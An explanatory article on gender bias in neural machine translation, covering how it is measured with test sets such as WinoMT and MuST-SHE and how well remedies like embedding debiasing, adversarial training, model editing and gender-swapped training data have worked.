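# Reducing gender bias in neural machine translation: the methods tried, their reported effects, and how they compare with methods for large language models

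## Why do translation systems get gender wrong, and how is the error measured?

Machine translation systems often give people the wrong grammatical gender. Many default to masculine forms when the source text gives no gender, and sometimes even when it makes clear that the person is a woman. Many also follow stereotypes about occupations, using masculine forms for engineers and feminine forms for nurses. Researchers call this gender bias in machine translation. Since about 2018 they have proposed dozens of ways to reduce it in neural systems, which had by then overtaken the older statistical ones.

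The problem reached a wide scientific audience through a comment in *Nature* by Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when Schiebinger (2014) ran the text through Google Translate, it repeatedly used "he" where it should have used "she". She attributed this to "he" being more common than "she" on the web. In the summer of 2012, she had raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard. After listening for about twenty minutes, they said, "We can fix that!" Schiebinger welcomed the offer but thought it would be better to consider gender from the start of a project than to constantly retrofit for women.

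In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the subject, 51 of which propose a remedy. They found that no remedy was clearly best, and they doubt that a purely technical fix exists.

### Why a translation has to choose

Languages differ in how often they require speakers to mark gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish mark gender only in a few words like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns like "she" and "he". In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, nouns, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs have masculine and feminine forms. For example, "She is a good friend" marks gender once, the Turkish *o iyi bir arkadaş*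 does not mark it, and the Spanish *ella es una buena amiga* marks it four times.

Errors arise when the target language requires a gender that the source text doesn't specify. "The doctor had been busy" could describe a man or a woman, but a translator has to choose between *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin* in German, or *el doctor* and *la doctora* in Spanish. Translating from Finnish into English creates the same problem with pronouns. *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* uses the same gender-neutral pronoun for a doctor and a nurse. When Savoldi and colleagues tried it on DeepL and Google Translate in February 2025, the result was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." English translations can avoid the choice by using singular "they", but German and Spanish have no equivalent that most speakers accept.

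A different kind of error occurs when the source does indicate a person's gender. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, give the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy". They argue that a human translator would take "she" to be the doctor and write the feminine *die Ärztin*. A system that writes the masculine *der Arzt* loses information in the source and mistranslates the sentence. If the source says only "The doctor had been busy", *der Arzt* may well be correct, and the translation can't be faulted by itself. The bias then appears only across many sentences, when the system translates nearly all doctors as men and nearly all nurses as women.

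Source sentences that indicate a person's gender and those that leave it ambiguous call for different remedies. Better training can teach a system to use a pronoun that is in the source, but it cannot recover a gender that the source never gave. For ambiguous sentences, it makes more sense to pursue other aims, such as showing the user both forms.

### How the systems learn

A dedicated translation system is a neural network that learns from source sentences paired with their translations. It usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The decoder then writes the translation from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, given the source and the words already written. Training adjusts the network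 to make the words in the reference translations more probable.

This procedure does not treat gender separately. If "doctor" is paired with *Arzt* in most of the training examples and with *Ärztin* in few, the system tends to choose the masculine word unless a "she" elsewhere in the sentence outweighs that tendency. In a collection of 17.5 million English-German sentence pairs, Saunders and Byrne counted 2.4 sentences with masculine words such as "he" or "man" for every one with feminine words.

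The output can be more skewed than the data. Suppose that a sentence has no gender cue and the decoder gives *Arzt* a probability of 70% and *Ärztin* 30%. If it always picks the more probable word, it will write *Arzt* every time. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. In US statistics, 38.5% of managers were women, but women made up only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in a large body of web news. None of the three systems in the study took any manager to be a woman. For translation, the 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues cites evidence that beam search, a common way of finding a highly probable sentence, favours the more frequent masculine pronouns, while random sampling does not.

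One wrong choice can also lead to another, because each new word depends on the words before it. Saunders and Byrne's English-German system translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" using the masculine *den Entwickler* for "the developer" and later *er* ("he") for "she".

The design of the network also affects gender errors. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) compared two multilingual systems trained on the same data, one with a single encoder and decoder for all languages and the other with a separate encoder and decoder for each. The shared system gave 51.65% of the people in a standard test the right gender when translating into German, and the separate one 65.48%. The gap shrank to less than three points when the team left Russian out of the training languages, so the size of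 the effect is uncertain. But because the two systems differed despite having the same training data, unequal data cannot be the whole explanation.

Unlike a typical dedicated translation system, a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4 or Gemini is usually decoder-only, meaning that a single network continues a text. It translates by continuing a request such as "Please translate the following English sentence into German". Savoldi and colleagues explain in the 2025 review that developers train LLMs mostly on text in single languages, and then on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), so that translation is one of many tasks they can do. A typical dedicated system accepts up to about 512 tokens, or pieces of words, while by 2024 some LLMs accepted as many as two million, so a gender cue several pages back can still influence the translation. A user can also add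 to the request that the doctor is a woman. But LLMs also take their probabilities from human writing, and the review reports a consensus that both proprietary and open LLMs reinforce stereotypes and default to masculine forms.

### WinoMT, step by step

Until 2019, the evidence on gender bias in translation into languages with grammatical gender consisted largely of examples and small tests. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that became a standard test of methods for reducing the bias. Each sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a translation into Spanish or German should use the feminine form of "doctor". The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine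 in 1,822 and a neutral "they" in the remaining 240.

Stanovsky and colleagues took the sentences from two collections written a year earlier to test coreference systems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) presented the larger one, WinoBias, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It covers 40 occupations. Resolving the pronoun requires world knowledge in some of its sentences, while syntax is enough in others. The smaller collection, Winogender, comes from Rudinger and colleagues, who paired 60 occupations with a second person, such as a passenger or a customer. They also asked people to resolve the pronouns, and 94.9% of the answers matched the intended ones.

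WinoBias also supplies the stereotype labels. Zhao and colleagues looked up the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, from 2% of carpenters to 95% of secretaries. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if its pronoun matches the majority gender in the occupation and anti-stereotypical otherwise. Because the labels depend only on these statistics, they sometimes differ from popular belief. For example, a female accountant counts as pro-stereotypical because 61% of accountants were women, and a female cook as anti-stereotypical because only 38% of cooks were.

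The test is automatic. The system translates all the sentences, and a word-alignment program then finds the word in each translation that corresponds to the person in question, such as *doctor* in *el doctor* for "doctor". A morphological analyser, a program that identifies a word's grammatical features from its form, determines whether that word is masculine or feminine, and the result is scored as right or wrong. The other person's gender is not scored, so a system could do well by making both the doctor and the nurse feminine whenever "her" occurs.

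This method needs no reference translations, so it is easy to extend to new languages, but both programs make mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers judge a sample of 100 translations for every system and language. The automatic judgments agreed with the human ones 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement between two human judges. Some errors come from the languages themselves. Hebrew spells the words for a male and a female baker identically, the French and Italian article *l'* is the same for both genders, and the Spanish *sastre*, "tailor", has no feminine form.

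### What the three scores can and cannot reveal

Results on WinoMT come as three numbers. Gender accuracy is the percentage of tested people who get the correct gender. ΔG is the F1 score for masculine people minus the F1 score for feminine people. F1 combines two proportions. For the masculine class, precision is the share of people translated as masculine who really were so, and recall is the share of masculine people whom the system translated as masculine:

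F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ΔS is performance on pro-stereotypical sentences minus performance on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues compute it from F1 scores, while Saunders and Byrne use accuracy. The ideal value for both ΔG and ΔS is zero. A positive ΔG means the system performs better on men than on women, and a positive ΔS means it performs better when people hold jobs that are statistically typical of their gender.

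No single one of these numbers is safe to read alone. Take a system that makes everyone masculine, and leave the 240 neutral sentences aside. It gets 1,826 people right and 1,822 wrong, so its accuracy is 1,826/3,648, or about 50%. Masculine recall is 1 and masculine precision 0.5005, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5005 × 1 / 1.5005 = 0.667. Feminine F1 is 0, since no feminine person comes out right, and ΔG is therefore about 67. But ΔS is 0. Men make up half of the pro-stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical ones, so the system scores 50% on both. Here it is beside three other imaginary systems:

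| Imaginary system | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the occupational statistics | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Real systems come close to the top row. Saunders and Byrne's English-Spanish system translated more than six people as masculine for every one it translated as feminine, so its low ΔS of 2.0 did not show an absence of stereotyping. Its accuracy was 49.6% and its ΔG was 36.7. Its training data, from the United Nations, had almost as many feminine sentences as masculine ones, but many of the feminine ones contained phrases like "empower women", which teach a system nothing about women doctors. An English-French system tested by Costa-jussà and colleagues had a ΔS of 0.06 with an accuracy of 45.55%. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the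 ratio of masculine to feminine outputs. Minimal pair accuracy is a stricter measure that uses pairs of sentences differing only in "he" or "she". It counts a pair as correct only if both translations are right, so the all-masculine system would score zero.

### What the 2019 test found

Stanovsky and colleagues ran four commercial systems on WinoMT in up to eight target languages. The versions they tested are now years out of date, but much of the later work on remedies used their results as a baseline. The results for Spanish and German were as follows.

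| System (2019) | Accuracy: Spanish | German | ΔG: Spanish | German | ΔS: Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 47.3% | 74.1% | 36.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate | 59.4% | 62.4% | 15.4 | 12.0 | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| Google Translate | 53.1% | 59.4% | 23.4 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| SYSTRAN | 45.6% | 48.6% | 46.3 | 34.5 | 15.0 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's system had the highest accuracy in any language, 74.1% for German. Its ΔG there was zero, so it performed equally well on men and women, but its ΔS of 30.2 showed strong stereotyping. All other results were better for men than for women, and ΔS was positive for every system in every language. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had the lowest ΔS, 5.3, but also the highest ΔG, 49.4. Their accuracy was 47.0%, the same as an all-masculine system would get on the full 3,888 sentences if the neutral ones counted as errors.

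Several results fall below that mark, such as Google's 39.6% for Italian and 37.7% for Russian. A system that produced only masculine and feminine forms would have to do worse than chance to score so low. It is more probable that the analysis found no gender in a fair number of the translations, which makes comparisons of accuracy between languages less reliable than comparisons between systems in the same language.

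One of the translations shows how a masculine default differs from a stereotype. Google Translate rendered "the baker" in "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" as *el panadero*, a male baker, even though it translated "she" as *ella*. Women made up 65% of bakers in the statistics, so following them would have correctly made the baker female.

Stanovsky and colleagues also tried putting "pretty" before the noun for every woman and "handsome" before the noun for every man. Adding "pretty" to "the baker" changed Google's Spanish output to the feminine *la panadera bonita*. Google's accuracy over the whole test rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. This is useless as a remedy because someone must first work out whom the pronoun refers to, but it shows that the system could produce the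 feminine noun, and that a stereotyped adjective next to the noun often had an effect when the more distant pronoun did not.

A good score on WinoMT would not have shown that any of these systems was free of gender bias. Rudinger and colleagues wrote that their own test sentences can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence. Later work, including *Revisiting English Winogender Schemas* (2024), has found faults in such artificial sentences.

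### Measuring the choice when there is no cue

Accuracy presupposes a right answer, and a gender-ambiguous source has none. Researchers instead measure how the output divides between masculine and feminine forms, a split that work on LLMs calls prior bias. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, did so for Korean into English. They wrote 4,236 short sentences of the type "S/he is a nurse" or "S/he is kind" with Korean pronouns that fit either sex, and counted the shares that came out feminine (*p*<sub>w</sub>), masculine (*p*<sub>m</sub>) and neutral (*p*<sub>n</sub>). Their score for a set of sentences is

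*P* = √(*p*<sub>w</sub> × *p*<sub>m</sub> + *p*<sub>n</sub>)

The score equals 1 if every translation is neutral, 0.5 if half are masculine and half feminine, and 0 if they are all masculine or all feminine. On the sentences about occupations, Google Translate produced 6.9% feminine, 0.06% neutral and about 93% masculine forms, which gives a score of 0.25. The Korean services Papago and Kakao scored 0.22 and 0.12.

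About 20% of Google's translations were feminine with the informal pronoun *kyay*, but none were with the formal *ku salam* ("that person"). Cho and colleagues suspect that such words are more often associated with men in formal writing, such as news and technical reports. They also warn that a larger feminine share isn't necessarily progress, since it may come entirely from words that people associate with women. For example, a system that switched from "he" for everyone to "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses would raise its score.

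### Real speech, and the check on general quality

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, built the MuST-SHE test set from recordings of TED talks because they wanted sentences that people had actually spoken. It has a little over 1,000 segments each for translation from English into Italian and into French, with nearly equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. In about half of the segments, the speakers talk about themselves, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". If the speaker is a woman, the Italian should be *nata e cresciuta*, but the English text doesn't indicate her gender. In the other segments, a word such as "she" or "mum" does.

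Every segment comes with a correct translation and a copy in which all the gendered words have the opposite gender (*nato e cresciuto*). Comparing a system's output with both versions shows which form it used, for adjectives and participles as well as job titles. Often the system used neither form because it phrased the sentence differently. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) therefore separates term coverage, the share of the gendered words that a system produces in either form, from gender accuracy, the share of those produced words that have the correct gender. An accuracy below 50% means that the system produces the wrong gender more often than the correct one.

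Bentivogli and colleagues tested one such case, a pipeline that transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, so the translation step has no access to the speaker's voice. When women spoke about themselves, its French output had the correct form for 20.4% of the gendered words and the masculine form for 37.5%. Counting only the words it produced in either form, its accuracy was about 35%.

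BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, would not have revealed the gender errors. It scores a translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a human reference, and only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words in MuST-SHE carry the gender at issue. When Bentivogli and colleagues gave the French pipeline each speaker's gender, the share of feminine words it got right rose from 39.6% to 53.8%, but BLEU stayed at 32.2. Savoldi and colleagues point out in the 2021 review that a masculine default may even raise the score on a general test set if the set has the same surplus of men as the training data.

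Studies of remedies also use BLEU to check whether a system that handles gender better has become worse at the rest of translation. The standard sign of this is a fall in BLEU on ordinary text. BLEU cannot be calculated on WinoMT, which has no reference translations. Saunders and Byrne, for example, measured gender accuracy on WinoMT and BLEU on separate test sets, which for German and Spanish consisted of news.

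## Does removing gender from a model's internal representations help?

If a network has learned from its training data to associate doctors with men, researchers can try to delete that association from the numbers it uses to represent the word "doctor". They had a method for doing this to single words by 2016, and in 2019 it became one of the first remedies for gender bias tried in neural translation. But a translation model also needs gender information, because without it the model cannot use the "she" in a sentence about a doctor to choose *die Ärztin*, the German for a female doctor.

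### Projecting gender out of a word

A word embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that represents a word. Programs learn embeddings from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that embeddings learned from Google News also contained the stereotype in their title. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the differences. They called it the gender direction, *g*. To debias a word, they removed the part of its vector that lies along *g*:

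*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*

Here *w* is the word's vector, *g* has length 1, and *w*·*g* is their dot product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

In an imaginary two-dimensional embedding, "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). "She" minus "he" is (1.6, 0), so *g* is (1, 0). For "nurse", *w*·*g* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the debiased vector is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Bolukbasi and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1, which gives (0, 1). Measured by the dot product, the similarity of "nurse" to "she" falls from 0.96 to 0.6, and its similarity to "he" rises from 0 to 0.6.

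The procedure removes gender only from words that should not have it, and keeps it in words like "she" and "queen", which are gendered by definition.

### The English-Spanish experiment

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, trained ten English-Spanish systems on 16.6 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, the European Parliament, news and the web. The baseline learned its embeddings during training, as usual. The other nine started with one of three kinds of pre-trained embeddings in the encoder, the decoder or both. The three kinds were plain GloVe, a standard method of learning embeddings; hard-debiased GloVe, which is GloVe after the projection; and GN-GloVe ("gender-neutral GloVe"), which confines gender to certain coordinates while it learns the embeddings.

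The test sentences followed the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", with occupations from US labour statistics. "Friend" should become *amiga* here, and *amigo* if the sentence has "him". In other versions the names "Mary" and "John" replaced the pronouns. All ten systems wrote *amigo* for "him" and "John" at least 99.9% of the time. For women, the results varied enormously:

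| Embeddings | Placed in | BLEU | "her": *amiga* | "Mary": *amiga* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training (baseline) | – | 29.78 | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe | encoder | 30.21 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GloVe | decoder | 30.24 | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| GloVe | both | 30.62 | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | encoder | 30.16 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | decoder | 30.09 | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | both | 29.95 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
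| GN-GloVe | encoder | 29.12 | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | decoder | 30.13 | 97.2% | 51.8% |
| GN-GloVe | both | 30.74 | 99.6% | 56.4% |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report a gain of 30 percentage points over the baseline for "Mary", from 69.5% to 100% with hard-debiased embeddings in both parts. Plain GloVe in both parts already reached 90%, so only the last ten points can be credited to debiasing. For "her", the baseline was already 99.8% accurate, which left almost no room for improvement.

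Several of the debiased systems did worse than the baseline. Hard-debiased embeddings in the decoder alone produced *amiga* for only 12% of the sentences with "her" and for none with "Mary". GN-GloVe scored below the baseline on "Mary" wherever it was placed, although it also had the highest BLEU score of all. These results show no clear pattern, and the paper gives only one result per set-up, so some of the differences may be due to chance in a particular training run. The embeddings also kept changing during training, so the systems could have relearned the old associations.

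The percentages cover only the word "friend", not the occupation. For "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a refrigeration mechanic", only the system with GN-GloVe in both parts produced the feminine *mecánica*. Most of the others used *mi amiga* but the masculine *mecánico*. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà write that this set-up was better at the gender of occupations, especially technical ones, but they give no figures.

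### What the projection leaves behind

Two months later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both debiasing methods mostly hide the bias. In a real embedding, removing one direction out of several hundred barely changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

To test this, they took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of these words and had it predict whether each of the other 4,000 had been associated with men or women. It was right for 88.9% of them after hard debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. With GN-GloVe it was right for 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary GloVe.

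Gonen and Goldberg's result means that a network which receives debiased embeddings could still infer that "nurse" is stereotypically female. They did not test any translation system, so the result doesn't show that a translation network does this, or how many wrong articles and nouns would follow. It does show that a stereotype can remain when its projection on *g* is zero. Gender information can also remain in LLMs after attempts to change it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), newly trained classifiers recovered the original gender from 89–99% of Llama-2-7B's internal states after standard methods had pushed the model towards the other gender. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.3%.

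### Why a fixed projection suits translation networks poorly

The projection assumes that each word has one vector, which in a modern translation system is true only at the input. "Doctor" enters the encoder with the same vector in every sentence, and each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words. By the last layer, the vector for "doctor" in a sentence with "she" differs from the one in a sentence with "he", which is necessary for a correct translation. A projection at the input can't remove gender information that later layers add. Applying the same *g* to those layers would also make little sense, because they represent words in a different space.

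These systems also split less common words into pieces, and there is no reason to expect a piece of an occupation word to have the gender association of the whole word. When the target language is Spanish, a gender direction mixes grammar with stereotype, because nouns such as *mesa* ("table") are feminine for reasons unrelated to women. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) warns that techniques for English embeddings cannot be applied directly to languages with grammatical gender.

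*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) measured how much these obstacles matter. It tested the projection and two newer methods in OPUS-MT, an open translation system, on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences of WinoMT. One of the newer methods, LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary, from detecting gender in them. Debiasing every token in the vocabulary garbled the translations. Debiasing only the occupations that the system stores as a single token worked best, but even then accuracy rose by about four points in German, three in Hebrew and almost none in Russian. The gains follow the same order as the share of occupations that are single tokens: 83% in German, 65% in Hebrew and 59% in Russian.

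LEACE's effect also depended on where it was applied. It raised average accuracy in the decoder but lowered it by nearly five points at the encoder's input. The paper suggests that linear methods work best at the end of the network, after all the nonlinear layers. Both LEACE and the projection lowered BLEU only slightly.

### Penalising a system for encoding gender

Adversarial training doesn't need a fixed gender direction because it tries to remove gender information while the model is learning. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the translation model's representation of a sentence, while the translation model learns to translate well and make that prediction fail. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (Fleisig and Fellbaum, 2022) applied this method to T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, while fine-tuning it on 100,000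 sentence pairs each for English-French and English-German.

Training normally changes a model's weights *W* in the direction that reduces its translation error, *L*<sub>P</sub>. This direction is the opposite of the gradient ∇*L*<sub>P</sub>. With *L*<sub>A</sub> as the adversary's error, Fleisig and Fellbaum replace that gradient with

∇*L*<sub>P</sub> − proj<sub>∇*L*<sub>A</sub></sub>∇*L*<sub>P</sub> − *α*∇*L*<sub>A</sub>

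The middle term removes the part of the translation step that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning to translate does not help the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's error, and *α* sets how strongly.

Ordinary training sentences have no gender labels, so the adversary also needs a target to predict. In the "gender direction" version, the target is how far the sentence's representation extends along a direction found from ten word pairs, much as in the 2016 work. In the "pronoun" version, the target is 1 if the sentence has a feminine pronoun, −1 if it has a masculine one and 0 if it has both.

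| Language and method | BLEU | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French: baseline | 30.7 | 53.5% | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| French: gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9% | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| French: pronoun | 33.0 | 62.9% | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| German: baseline | 28.4 | 53.7% | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| German: gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7% | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| German: pronoun | 29.9 | 78.9% | 10.0 | 0.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from debiasing embeddings. The gender direction version cut ΔG by 86% in French and 91% in German, and BLEU fell in only one of the four cases. However, the BLEU figures are not directly comparable, because some models trained for one pass through the data and others for two or three.

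The effect on stereotyping was less consistent. In French, the pronoun version barely changed ΔS, the measure of stereotyping, and in German, the gender direction version raised it from 1.5 to 7.3. The German baseline probably had a low ΔS because it defaulted strongly to masculine forms, and a system that begins to use feminine forms has more opportunity to use them stereotypically.

The penalty on gender information probably made gender more accurate because Fleisig and Fellbaum masked the gendered pronouns in the English training sentences. The penalty therefore fell on gender that the model inferred from other words, such as occupations, and the pronouns were available again in the test. If so, the method worked because it discouraged guessing from those other words without discouraging the use of pronouns.

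Fleisig and Fellbaum did not test how well a new classifier could predict gender from the trained model's representations. Earlier work suggests that some gender information may remain. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training to hide the gender of Twitter users from a text classifier. The adversary's accuracy at predicting gender ended at around 50%, no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same representations reached 58.5%, compared with 60.1% without adversarial training.

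### Systems that encode more gender can translate it better

Costa-jussà and colleagues found that multilingual systems with separate encoders and decoders handled gender better in German than the system with a shared encoder and decoder. They also examined what gender information the encoders had stored. They trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the encoder's output vectors for "the" and for the occupation in 1,000 WinoMT sentences, then tested it on the other 2,888. Because "the" has no gender in English, any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence.

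The separate encoders stored more gender information than the shared one, for both kinds of word. Their translations were also more accurate in Spanish and French. When the training languages included Russian, the separate encoders' accuracy was 57.9% in Spanish and 49.1% in French, compared with 44.8% and 43.7% for the shared encoder. BLEU was almost the same for both systems. The shared system also concentrated its attention on fewer source words in most languages, which may have made it more likely to miss the pronoun.

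However, the shared system was slightly more accurate in Russian, at 35.4% against 32.1%. ΔS was also higher for the separate systems in all four languages; in Spanish it was 21.5, against 6.8 for the shared system. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the shared system's low ΔS to its poor accuracy on both stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. But a gap of 21.5 still means that the separate Spanish system, which encoded more gender information, was far more accurate on people in stereotypical jobs than on others.

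Speech translation is a sharper test because the speaker's voice may be the only cue to their gender. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared a traditional encoder-decoder with two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, that connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter. A classifier could recover the speaker's gender almost perfectly from the traditional system (an average F1 of 94.6) but hardly at all from SeamlessM4T (54.0) or ZeroSwot (61.4). When women spoke about themselves, the traditional system used the correct gender for 78.5% of the relevant words it produced, ZeroSwot for 50.7% and SeamlessM4T for 14.3%. The newer systems still translated better overall.

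Fucci and colleagues conclude that encoding gender made the output fairer to women, contrary to the usual view that removing it is fairer. They also note that voice does not reliably indicate a person's gender, and that using biometric traits to determine gender raises ethical problems. The correlation comes from only three systems, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot prove that the lost information caused the errors. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from LLMs tuned for translation, where switching off a few attention heads disrupts feminine forms but leaves masculine ones largely intact.

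### Erasing the stereotype and keeping the fact

The goal should therefore be to remove the link between "doctor" and men while keeping the link between "she" and women, not to remove all gender information. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) attempted this in *Dual Debiasing* with ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter LLM already fine-tuned for translation. They used prompts about 219 occupations to find the stereotypical gender signal in 11 of its layers, and prompts with pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find the factual signal. They then edited the weights to erase the stereotypical signal, either ignoring the factual signal or sparing the dimensions that carry much of it.

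| ALMA-R on WinoMT | German: ΔS | ΔG | Czech: ΔS | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Stereotype erased | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Some factual gender spared | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| More factual gender spared | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Plain erasure reduced stereotyping but made the model considerably worse on women than on men. Preserving some factual gender information undid this in German, with little loss of the improvement in ΔS. Preserving more of it made the German output better for women than for men. In Czech, no setting returned ΔG to its original value. Stereotypes and factual gender overlap in the model's weights, and the threshold that best separates them was different for each language. All three edits also lowered the quality of translation from English, by about one to one and a half points on COMET, a learned quality score,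 and by about three to four on chrF, which measures character overlap.

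## Does balancing the training data by swapping genders help?

Researchers can change the data a system learns from instead of removing gender from its internal representations. Counterfactual data augmentation copies sentences that mention a man or a woman and swaps the gender in the copy. For example, it adds "She is an engineer" to data containing "He is an engineer", so that "engineer" appears equally often with each pronoun. A program can do this in English with little more than a list of words, but in a language with grammatical gender it has to analyse the whole sentence. Training data for translation also need matching changes in both languages.

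### One sentence pair with two people

Zhao and colleagues, who created WinoBias, used a list of English word pairs such as "brother" and "sister" to make gender-swapped copies of training text for coreference systems. The systems then stereotyped much less and performed as well as before. Even in English, the list is not quite enough, because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her work".

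Spanish is much harder. Take this invented pair:

- The new engineer apologised to the nurse because he had been rude.
- *El nuevo ingeniero se disculpó con la enfermera porque había sido grosero.*

To make the engineer a woman, the English sentence needs one change, from "he" to "she". The Spanish needs four, and one of them, *grosero* ("rude"), is at the other end of the sentence. Swapping words from a list goes wrong in different ways depending on what is on the list:

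| What the program swaps | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | *El nuevo ingeniera se disculpó con la enfermero porque había sido grosero* | Articles and adjectives no longer agree with the nouns |
| Nouns and articles | *La nuevo ingeniera se disculpó con el enfermero porque había sido grosero* | *Nuevo* and *grosero* are still masculine |
| Every gendered word | *La nueva ingeniera se disculpó con el enfermero porque había sido grosera* | Grammatical, but the nurse has become a man |
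| Only words about the engineer | *La nueva ingeniera se disculpó con la enfermera porque había sido grosera* | None |

The most harmful mistake would be to change the gender of the wrong person. If the program made the nurse a man and left the engineer unchanged, the Spanish would be grammatical, but pairing it with "because she had been rude" would teach the system to translate a female engineer as *el ingeniero*, the error the method is supposed to correct.

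### Changing one noun and everything that agrees with it

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a way to swap gender in a sentence while keeping it grammatical. A program parses the sentence, recording each word's dictionary form, its grammatical features and the word it depends on. It then switches the gender of one noun that refers to a person. A statistical model predicts which other words must change, and an inflection program writes the new forms. *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled") becomes *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, while *es* and *muy* stay the same.

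The statistical model is a Markov random field, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of grammatical tags in the sentence:

Pr(**m** | *T*, **p**) ∝ ∏ *φ*<sub>i</sub>(*m*<sub>i</sub>) × *ψ*(*m*<sub>i</sub>, *m*<sub>j</sub> | *p*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>j</sub>, *ℓ*)

Here **m** is the list of tags, such as "masculine singular", **p** is the list of parts of speech, and *T* is the tree of links between words. The product runs over all the links. Each link joins a word *i* to the word *j* it depends on and has a label *ℓ*, such as "adjective modifying a noun". The model learns the factor *ψ* from sentences that linguists have annotated, and *ψ* is high if the tags of the two words fit together. The factor *φ* discourages unnecessary changes because it equals *α*, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

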